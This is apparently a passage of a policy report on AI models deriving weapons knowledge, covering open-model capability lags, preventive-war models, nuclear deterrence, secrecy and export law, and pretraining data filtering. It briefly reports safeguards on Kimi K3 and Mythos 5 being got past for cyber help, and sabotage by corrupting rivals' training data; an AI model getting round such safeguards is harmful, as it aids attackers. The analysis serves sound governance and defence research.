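| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's two general figures don't show narrowing. The two organisations' cyber figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend between July and October.

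When closed models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, the model behind AISI's estimate, probably led open-weight models on cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which the newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

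Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some hosting companies may run open models in a degraded form, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

None of these figures measures the ability to derive weapon principles, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the nearest evidence, a biology comparison from August 2025. OpenAI found that its open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Open models may therefore already have been very close behind closed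 ones in some weapons-relevant knowledge. But troubleshooting questions are much weaker evidence of whether an open model could find a new principle.

The lag matters most to groups that developers of closed models would refuse or ban. A well-resourced user can also train an open model further, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers should treat an open model as dangerous even if it is less capable when released than a closed model they would treat the same way.

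The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another approach, which is to ask how much risk a release adds to what existing models and technologies already make possible. This avoids counting help that people could already get elsewhere. But many releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot, and nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

### Surveillance and targeting

The discussion so far has focused on weapons that a model might help someone build. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object in *Mind the Gap* that the attention to CBRN weapons hides a kind of proliferation already under way, the use of AI to watch people and choose targets. This use falls under the military category of ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance).

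Their argument begins with personal data. Commercial models learn from large amounts of information about civilians, which an army or a hostile state can use to identify and track those people. Attackers can recover some training data through ordinary access to a model, so keeping its weights secret doesn't fully protect that information. Rules based only on computing power also fail to address this risk. The 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model, which almost no model had reached at the time.

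Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems the Israeli military used in Gaza, as a precedent. They argue that these systems relied on personal data and error-prone predictions and contributed to many civilian deaths. They acknowledge that the systems are not general-purpose models, but companies have proposed using such models for similar work, including writing targeting reports. The remedies they consider include removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

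Multiplying the chances of success at each step supports much of this objection. An army that already has weapons, sensors and the intent to use them can act on a better target list immediately, so its remaining steps are likely to succeed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card also reports no tests on conventional arms, which fits the complaint about narrow attention.

The paper has weaker evidence for the specific danger from personal data inside commercial models. Its examples are purpose-built systems that use personal data and proposals to use general-purpose models. None shows anyone extracting a person's details from a commercial model and using them to choose a target. Governments can also buy personal data from brokers, so removing it from training sets might not deprive them of much.

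One argument for focusing on CBRN weapons is that an attack with them could kill far more people than targeting errors do. With invented numbers, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as targeting errors that reliably kill 1,000 people a year. This is a fair reason to keep testing models for help with catastrophic weapons, but not to leave targeting tools out of arms policy. The comparison also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, whereas investigators can at least try to count the people whom targeting errors have killed.

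## How derived weapons knowledge could lead to escalation

A new weapon adds nothing to a state's military power until somebody builds it, but rival governments may react much earlier. A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's AI is close to working out a powerful weapon might attack, sabotage the work, expand its own arsenal or put its forces on higher alert.

### Fear of a sudden breakthrough

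In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND warned a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon" with little notice. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. He gives the example of a program so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that the enemy couldn't retaliate against a cyberattack with one of its own. Mitre presents this as a possibility to plan for and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

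A rival would find it hard to check for such a breakthrough, especially a derived principle, because working one out does not change how a data centre looks from outside. A uranium enrichment plant needs buildings and electricity, which a rival can look for, though Allison and Herzog think even those may become easier to hide.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why two governments often fail to avoid war by telling each other the truth about their strength. War harms both sides, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer, but each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to hide or exaggerate it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side about a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had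 improved. Explaining this to the Russians might have revealed how Japan planned to win, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe it anyway.

To convince a rival that it has a new weapon principle, a state might have to reveal enough for the rival to copy the idea or prepare against it. A state whose models have found no such principle can't prove that they haven't.

Governments may have to act on guesses. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that what leaders believe about AI can matter as much as what it can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. However, people in a role-playing exercise may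 be bolder than a president whose decisions put real cities at risk.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state may also attack a rival it fully understands. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, such as control of a trade route, and one of them is about to become stronger. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ if they fought now, and with probability p₂ from next year on. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the value.

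Powell (2006) works out what the declining state can hope for if it waits. After the shift, the rising state could get p₂(1 − d) a year by fighting, so it won't accept less than that in a peaceful deal. The declining state can therefore keep at most

1 − p₂(1 − d)

a year. Fighting now would give it (1 − p₁)(1 − d) a year on average. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state does better by fighting now when

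(p₂ − p₁)(1 − d) > d

Suppose war destroys 20% of the value and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 80%. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to the declining state, while the best peace it can expect is worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so it should attack. If the rising state's chance were going up only to 50%, peace would be worth 0.60 and attacking would be a mistake.

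In the first case, both states could do better by splitting the full value instead of fighting, but the rising state can't credibly promise to stay generous once it is strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and points out that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, even if it expects no later attack.

Fearon gives a condition that is easier to meet:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

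δ is the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year, and c is the cost of war to the declining state, measured in years of the whole prize. Setting δ = 0.9 and c = 1.2 matches the 20% destruction above. For the smaller shift, from 40% to 50%, the left side is then 0.05 and the right side is 0.012, so the declining state attacks, unlike in Powell's example. The results differ because in Fearon's model the rising state makes all the demands, and once strong it takes as much as it can without provoking a war. In Powell's example, the declining state makes the offers and concedes only what it must. Whether a modest shift in power leads to war can therefore depend on how hard the rising state will bargain later.

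Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. He thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war on its own, and he suspects that preventive motives usually combine with other causes.

If war would destroy at least half the value at stake, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition, because p₂ − p₁ can't exceed 1. This is reassuring for nuclear rivals, since a nuclear war would presumably destroy far more than half of anything worth fighting over. But it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one fought now, which would no longer be true if one side gained a weapon that could disarm the other.

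### Would AI shift power quickly enough?

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The size of that risk depends on how fast power shifts. Powell's general condition compares the shift in a single round of bargaining with what the two sides save by not fighting. If the rise from 40% to 80% takes five years, at 8 points a year, each year's shift is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064, well below the 0.2 that war would destroy. The states can then adjust the deal a little every year, and the shift in power no longer forces them into war.

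Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid shifts in power from economic growth are "exceedingly rare". AI might cause such a shift if it gave a state a new weapon without a slow build-up, but Fearon doubts that it would. In his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, he imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Someone would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small production decisions, and an armed force would have to learn to use the drones. People disagree about those decisions and hold private information, and a better design solves neither problem. Mitre likewise says that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than getting it first.

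The speed of the Aires Tide project is some evidence on the other side. But the project produced only a few test vehicles, and a state's chances of winning a war wouldn't change much until it had produced and deployed a real weapon in quantity.

Cyberweapons are the clearest exception because an exploit doesn't have to be manufactured once a model has written a working version. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is therefore sensible. It is less clear that a cyberattack alone would change a side's chance of winning a war by 25 percentage points or more, as Powell's condition requires in the example above.

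A lead based on derived knowledge may also be short. If one country's model can work out a principle from public science, a rival's model of similar ability may be able to do the same a few months later. Learning that the weapon exists would also help the rival, as it helped the Livermore physicists. A lead that depends on better factories or secret test data should last longer. For most physical weapons, then, derivation by itself looks too slow or too easy to match to meet Powell's condition, but a government could believe otherwise and act on that belief. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND study found that the risk of preventive attack depends heavily on such beliefs.

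### Racing under uncertainty

A government that rejects war may still race. RAND compares the pursuit of AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country fears that slowing down would hand the other a decisive edge. With invented payoffs for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores 1 point more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

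Shared dangers can change this. Suppose that each country that races takes 2 points from both countries, because weapons knowledge spreads to terrorists or an accident harms everyone. A country that races now gains 1 point and loses 2, so holding back is better whatever its rival does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The result depends on both governments taking the dangers seriously, and on each suffering from its own racing as well as its rival's.

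A long arms race can become a reason for war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely. Eisenhower thought it might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government", and wondered whether duty to later generations might require starting the war at the best moment. He never started one, which is a reason for caution about models that predict an attack.

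Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states don't know what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in effect that speed is the problem, since competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Brundage's view seems stronger for weapons knowledge, because Kreps's argument depends on states seeing each other's progress, and weapon designs are among the last things they would show.

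#### A "capabilities race"

Williams, the head of NNSA, is more optimistic about the American side of this competition. He wants his agency to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional" nuclear weapons beyond those already planned, and to do so quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He says the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, which he distinguishes from an arms race because it centres on advanced science and manufacturing. He believes that being able to field tailored weapons quickly discourages rivals from introducing new kinds of nuclear weapons to gain an advantage.

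If Russia spent ten years on a new weapon and the United States could answer it in one, Russia's advantage would last a year and might not be worth the money. A state that can respond quickly may also have less need to build weapons in advance.

But Russia and China can't easily tell an ability to respond from an ability to go first. Laboratories that could answer a new weapon in a year could also introduce one in a year, and by Powell's condition a faster shift in power is more dangerous. A rival's obvious response is to build its own rapid design system. Williams's argument might hold once every major power had such a system, since no one could then expect an advantage to last, but it hardly covers the years in which only one of them does. He also runs the agency that would get the money, and his article cites no case of a rival dropping a weapon for this reason.

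### Threats to nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state deters attack because it could retaliate with the weapons that survived. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could end this deterrence by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to do six things at roughly the same time, which Pimpale thinks have been out of reach mostly because of their cost.

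| What the attacker must do | How Pimpale thinks an AI lead could help |
|---|---|
| Stop the other side launching on warning of an attack | Faster-arriving missiles and less trustworthy warning systems |
| Find and destroy submarines | Large satellite networks and underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same satellite networks |
| Destroy missile silos | More accurate missiles |
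| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Smaller warheads, with deaths in the tens of thousands instead of millions |

None of this requires a model to derive a new principle. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer version of the argument, says that the main systems rely on known technologies that are too expensive or slow to deploy at the necessary scale. AI would make them cheaper by automating the engineering. A new principle, such as an unknown way of detecting submarines, could make matters worse because the defender would not know what to guard against.

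The last row raises a concern about Williams's plans, because the precise and proportional weapons he wants are similar to those that Pimpale thinks would make it easier for leaders to contemplate a first strike.

#### Whether the costs fall far enough

Pimpale's argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's next weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage because it must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the missile's $1 million. In the article's example of a ratio that favours the defender, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold drop.

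The article's evidence suggests that even a tenfold drop in costs would be hard to achieve. It uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and 21–22% on administration. The other 31–51% goes on producing and operating the rockets, including materials, parts and technicians. If AI made all the research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall to about a third to a half of what they are now. Pimpale argues that bought parts would also get cheaper, since much of their price covers engineering and testing. That is plausible, but a tenfold drop would also require cutting the remaining costs by between two thirds and four fifths.

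Missile defence also has to work nearly perfectly. Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors with an accuracy of 55% each. If their failures were independent, firing four at each of 11 incoming missiles would stop any one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%

and all 11 with a probability of about 63%. More than a third of the time, at least one would get through. Real failures probably aren't independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the next. Pimpale calls current defences grossly inadequate and envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space.

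In a 2025 essay, Fearon doubts that any AI could make a disarming strike reliable. The strike would happen once, against forces that react, and nobody could rehearse all of it. Simulations might improve, but it would be very hard to know whether they had. The defender can use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random, or find ways to deliver weapons without missiles. Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike is too hard a computation for any machine.

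Pimpale accepts that defenders have options but thinks the leading state could adapt faster. He estimates that the project would take two to five years once that state had a sufficient AI lead. The longer article puts America's current lead over China at about seven months. Unless the lead grew considerably, China would have much of the same technology before the project was finished. Pimpale expects leads to grow once AI helps to build better AI, but notes that experiments would eventually limit how much AI can speed up military research.

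On this evidence, a disarming strike in the 2030s is possible but not very likely to work, though the prospect of one could still do harm. Suppose a nuclear war today would destroy 90% of what two states value, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 0.05 a year to the threatened state. If its rival will soon have a 95% chance of winning by a disarming strike that destroys only 2%, the threatened state can still hope for 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.07 in peace, so it should wait. If the rival's chance is 99%, that falls to 0.03, and the same reasoning favours war now. No sane government would start a nuclear war over such margins, but the calculation depends on an estimate of the strike's chance of success, which nobody can test.

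Pimpale expects the more likely reactions to begin before anyone finishes building anything. Governments would enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. A false alarm would then be more dangerous because leaders would have less time to check it. Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, also accepts that these reactions are dangerous, though he thinks the threatened states would succeed in restoring their deterrents.

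### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that fears losing its deterrent might attack a rival's AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a proposal around this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that under MAIM, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The threat of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

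A lagging state might be tempted to sabotage a rival's computer system because this could be much less violent than bombing the country and would stop the shift in power before it happened. Pimpale lists similar options, including corrupting training data and disrupting supplies, but warns that they work only early on. Once a rival has trained a good enough model, sabotaging its next training run doesn't remove the model it already has. Direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

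The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas sabotage under MAIM would depend on a judgement about what a rival's model will soon be able to do. That judgement would be especially unreliable for derived weapons knowledge, because a model trained for ordinary science might be the one that works out the principle behind a weapon. Brundage distinguishes such strikes from threats against a state that has broken an agreed safety standard. In the second case, a government would at least know what it must do to avoid attack, but states would first have to agree on the standards.

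*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects using threats of attack between great powers to enforce controls on AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. This is sensible under Powell's condition, because a country that can absorb a rival's breakthrough loses less power from it and so has less reason to attack beforehand. Preparing this way also doesn't require knowing what the rival's models have found.

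### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced two arrangements on 25 September 2026: a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Reuters reported that China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could help with some of these dangers. If an AI agent broke into a military network by accident, a quick explanation might stop the other side from treating it as the start of an attack. The channel would help much less with a suspected breakthrough in weapons design. A state could easily deny a breakthrough whether or not it had made one, so by Fearon's argument the other side would learn nothing from the denial.

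The two governments may find it easier to talk about keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists. Fearon thinks they could share an interest in this, since neither gains if a small group can build a biological weapon. But the same models are useful for medicine and industry, which he expects to make any agreement extremely difficult to carry out.

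## Controlling knowledge that a model can work out again

Governments have usually controlled weapons knowledge by controlling whatever holds it, such as a document, a laboratory, a scientist with a security clearance or, more recently, a file of model weights. This works as long as the knowledge exists in only a few places. If a model can work out a secret again from textbooks, guarding every existing copy may not keep it secret. Controls on the materials needed to build a weapon, or on what someone does with an idea, depend much less on who has the knowledge.

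### Secret from the moment it exists

Most American secrets begin when an official decides to classify a document, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified.

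Zhang and Henderson explain that people who communicate Restricted Data can face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will help someone do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

As written, then, the law covers a nuclear weapon principle that a model derives without having read any secret. Ordinary classification would not cover it, because no official has yet seen the idea and classified it. The main court test of the doctrine, in 1979, involved a person who had worked out a weapon principle in a similar way.

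### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how hydrogen bombs work. As Judge Robert Warren recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine sent the department a copy in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

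The government argued that information from public sources can become secret when someone combines it, if publishing the combination would cause direct and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them.

Warren sided with the government. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe supported this view in an affidavit. Warren thought that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed enough expertise to pick out the relevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or guess correctly. He compared this with the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

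The judge didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb needs a large, sophisticated industry and "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists working on the chain reaction left an elementary step out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

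Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly blocking publication would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. Citing this "disparity of risk," he issued a preliminary injunction that was, to his knowledge, the first of its kind in American history.

That comparison depends on how bad each mistake would be and hardly at all on how likely it is, so almost any article about a terrible weapon would fail it. A better test would also depend on how much publication changes the chance of the disaster, and Warren's own remarks about industry suggest that the change was small.

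The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter described much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, but Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, thinks his opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions.

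The case shows how a secrecy law can fail when someone works out a secret again, even if the law covers what they work out. A court could bind Morland's publisher, but that didn't help once Hansen put together a similar account. A capable model with thousands of users could enable many more people to do what Hansen did.

The lawsuit probably also confirmed to Morland that part of his account of the bomb, which he couldn't test, was right. Prosecuting a developer over a model's output would likewise confirm that part of the output was right, and that would be very valuable to someone relying on the model's derivation.

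### Applying the Act to models

Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, and they see a high chance of liability even if the model put the answer together from public sources. Their reading relies on the government's 1979 argument that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together. But Warren also found that some of those concepts were not public, so his ruling gives their reading less support when all the concepts had already been published.

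They suggest that an open-weight model could be secret if training put nuclear information into its weights in a form the public could retrieve. Perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be secret, although nobody can yet separate those cleanly from the rest. For a closed model with effective filters, only the outputs might count as secret.

This reasoning suits a memorised secret better than one the model could derive. A model that could derive a weapon principle might contain only ordinary physics and mathematics. If that were enough to make its weights Restricted Data, any sufficiently capable model would be illegal to publish, and the same logic would seem to cover a talented physicist's brain. Zhang and Henderson leave open when the work of an autonomous research agent would become secret. Such an agent might produce a thousand pages of intermediate results overnight,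 before any person read them.

The Act's condition about intent raises another difficulty. Warren inferred that the magazine had "reason to believe" its article would do harm largely from the finding that the article could do harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could similarly infer the same about a developer, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models. Such an inference would give companies a reason to say less about what their tests find.

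The constitutional doubts are also serious. American courts start from a heavy presumption against banning publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because it involved historical material, the government had shown no convincing harm to security, and no specific statute applied. Another judge could accept those distinctions and still doubt that Congress may ban people from publishing their own scientific reasoning. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, but warns that requiring official approval may raise procedural due process questions.

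The Act also covers only nuclear information. A newly derived principle for a chemical, biological or conventional weapon would not be born secret, so officials would have to learn of it before they could classify it.

### When an answer becomes an export

American export rules cover a much wider range of technology. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict technical data about military equipment, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Both were written for transfers such as an engineer emailing a drawing to a foreign customer. Just Security argues that current models can probably generate controlled information of both kinds, and that a foreign adversary might get it through a chat window without obtaining the model's weights.

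These rules generally exempt published information. A passage that a model repeats from a public library book is normally free of export controls, but a result that the model derived for the first time might not be. The company running the model would have to tell the two apart for millions of answers a day, and even researchers with plenty of time often can't do this, as the contamination problem shows.

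#### Weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Exempting open models was sensible because nobody can recall a published file, but under the rule some closed models would also become exempt each time a stronger open model was released.

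In May 2025 the department told its staff not to enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the department did not rescind the rule then, although some accounts say it did. As of May 2026 the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal the rule, so it remained legally in effect but unenforced.

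#### Access

A month later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a broader order. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a company's warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the department exempted certain trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June.

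Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the power to do this within the United States. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but a Fable user sees only answers, never the weights or source code. In 2016 the department said that potential access alone was not a release. The definition also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

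Rozenshtein has also raised the theory that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it is information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory matters more for derived knowledge because it would apply however the model arrived at the answer. It would also avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item they could help develop. An Anthropic customer sued over the directive, but the department withdrew it a week later, before any ruling settled these questions.

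Even a lawful control on one company's model is of limited use if other models can do the same work. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that Chinese developers released the weights of comparable models around the time of the ban, though it concedes that this does not prove they match Mythos. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". On this evidence, an export control on a model delays access by months, which may still help if defenders use the time.

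### Removing text before training

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep out certain biological knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This step took little computing and passed more than 90% of documents. In the two-stage version, a small language model then classified the remaining documents by whether they were really about the unwanted subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

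The "strong" filter, used for one model, skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. For another model, the documents in the final part of training went through both filtering stages, which removed only 4.96%. The second stage therefore cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged.

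O'Brien and colleagues adjusted their measurements because a model could score well on the standard test without knowing the subject. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options.

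On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. They suggest that the scarcity of good training text may be the larger obstacle, since the public collection they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make.

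This is the best experimental evidence for any control in this section, but it concerns retrieval. The questions tested factual knowledge, and the models were too weak to say much about derivation. Simple arithmetic suggests where filtering should work. If a fact appears in m documents and the filter catches each with probability q, independently, then the chance of removing them all is

qᵐ

With q = 0.95, the filter has about a 60% chance of removing every copy of a fact stated in 10 documents, but only about a 0.6% chance for a fact stated in 100. A few surviving copies may do little harm, because a model usually needs several to learn a fact. Still, the filter is more likely to remove every copy of a rare, specialised fact, and O'Brien and colleagues also expect filtering to suit precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text.

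Assembly is harder to prevent. If a conclusion needs five facts, removing any one of them is enough to block it, so a developer who knows all five can concentrate on the rarest. But the developer has to know which facts are needed, and none of them may look dangerous alone. To prevent derivation, the developer would have to remove the premises, which may be basic physics or chemistry. The model would also keep the procedures for reasoning from them, since Ruis and colleagues found that models learn these from ordinary worked examples. This filter is attractive because it leaves general abilities intact, but that also leaves much of what a model would need to derive the missing idea.

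The filtered models also did well when a test supplied a passage that contained the answer. A filtered model connected to a search engine can therefore use whatever is still on the public internet. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search engine without the model. This objection is fair for a plainly stated fact, but less so for a conclusion that depends on information scattered across many documents, because the model can combine that information for the user.

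The researchers also trained models on false versions of the biology, but this did not reliably help, and the models' scores on the real subject sometimes went up. Disrupting a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects worked well alongside filtering, but no combination they tested withstood every attack.

### Filtering answers and limiting access

An output filter examines what a model writes, so it works the same way whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out. In principle, this makes it better suited to regenerated knowledge than removing text from the training data. But the filter has to recognise dangerous content, and specialists can give a filter such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier warning signs only for dangers they have thought of. A filter might catch a newly derived principle that shares enough vocabulary with known weapons, but it might miss one that reads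 like ordinary materials science or optics.

Design search can be even harder to recognise, because a program that adjusts dimensions and receives scores may output only numbers, and the same numbers could describe a medical instrument or part of a weapon.

Output filters also work only while the developer controls the model, which is one reason to restrict who may use a capable model at all. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to selected organisations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which a company removes sensitive knowledge from its model but lets trusted users connect it to a separate database. Verified researchers could then use the information, and the company could withdraw access from anyone who misused it.

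Restricting access to a closed model works against all four routes, but only until outsiders have an equally good one. Measured by general and cyber ability, that has recently taken several months. For design search, the restriction may gain no time at all, because the simulator matters so much. Simonds's small rocket model, for example, started from weights that anyone could download. A government worried about design search probably gains more by protecting its weapons codes and test data than by restricting chatbots. Those records are also harder to regenerate, since many come from experiments.

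### Vetting before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) set up a process for the government to examine models before their release. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and it gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level.

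Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. But the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive ten days after Trump signed the order, so developers may reasonably question whether cooperation is voluntary in practice.

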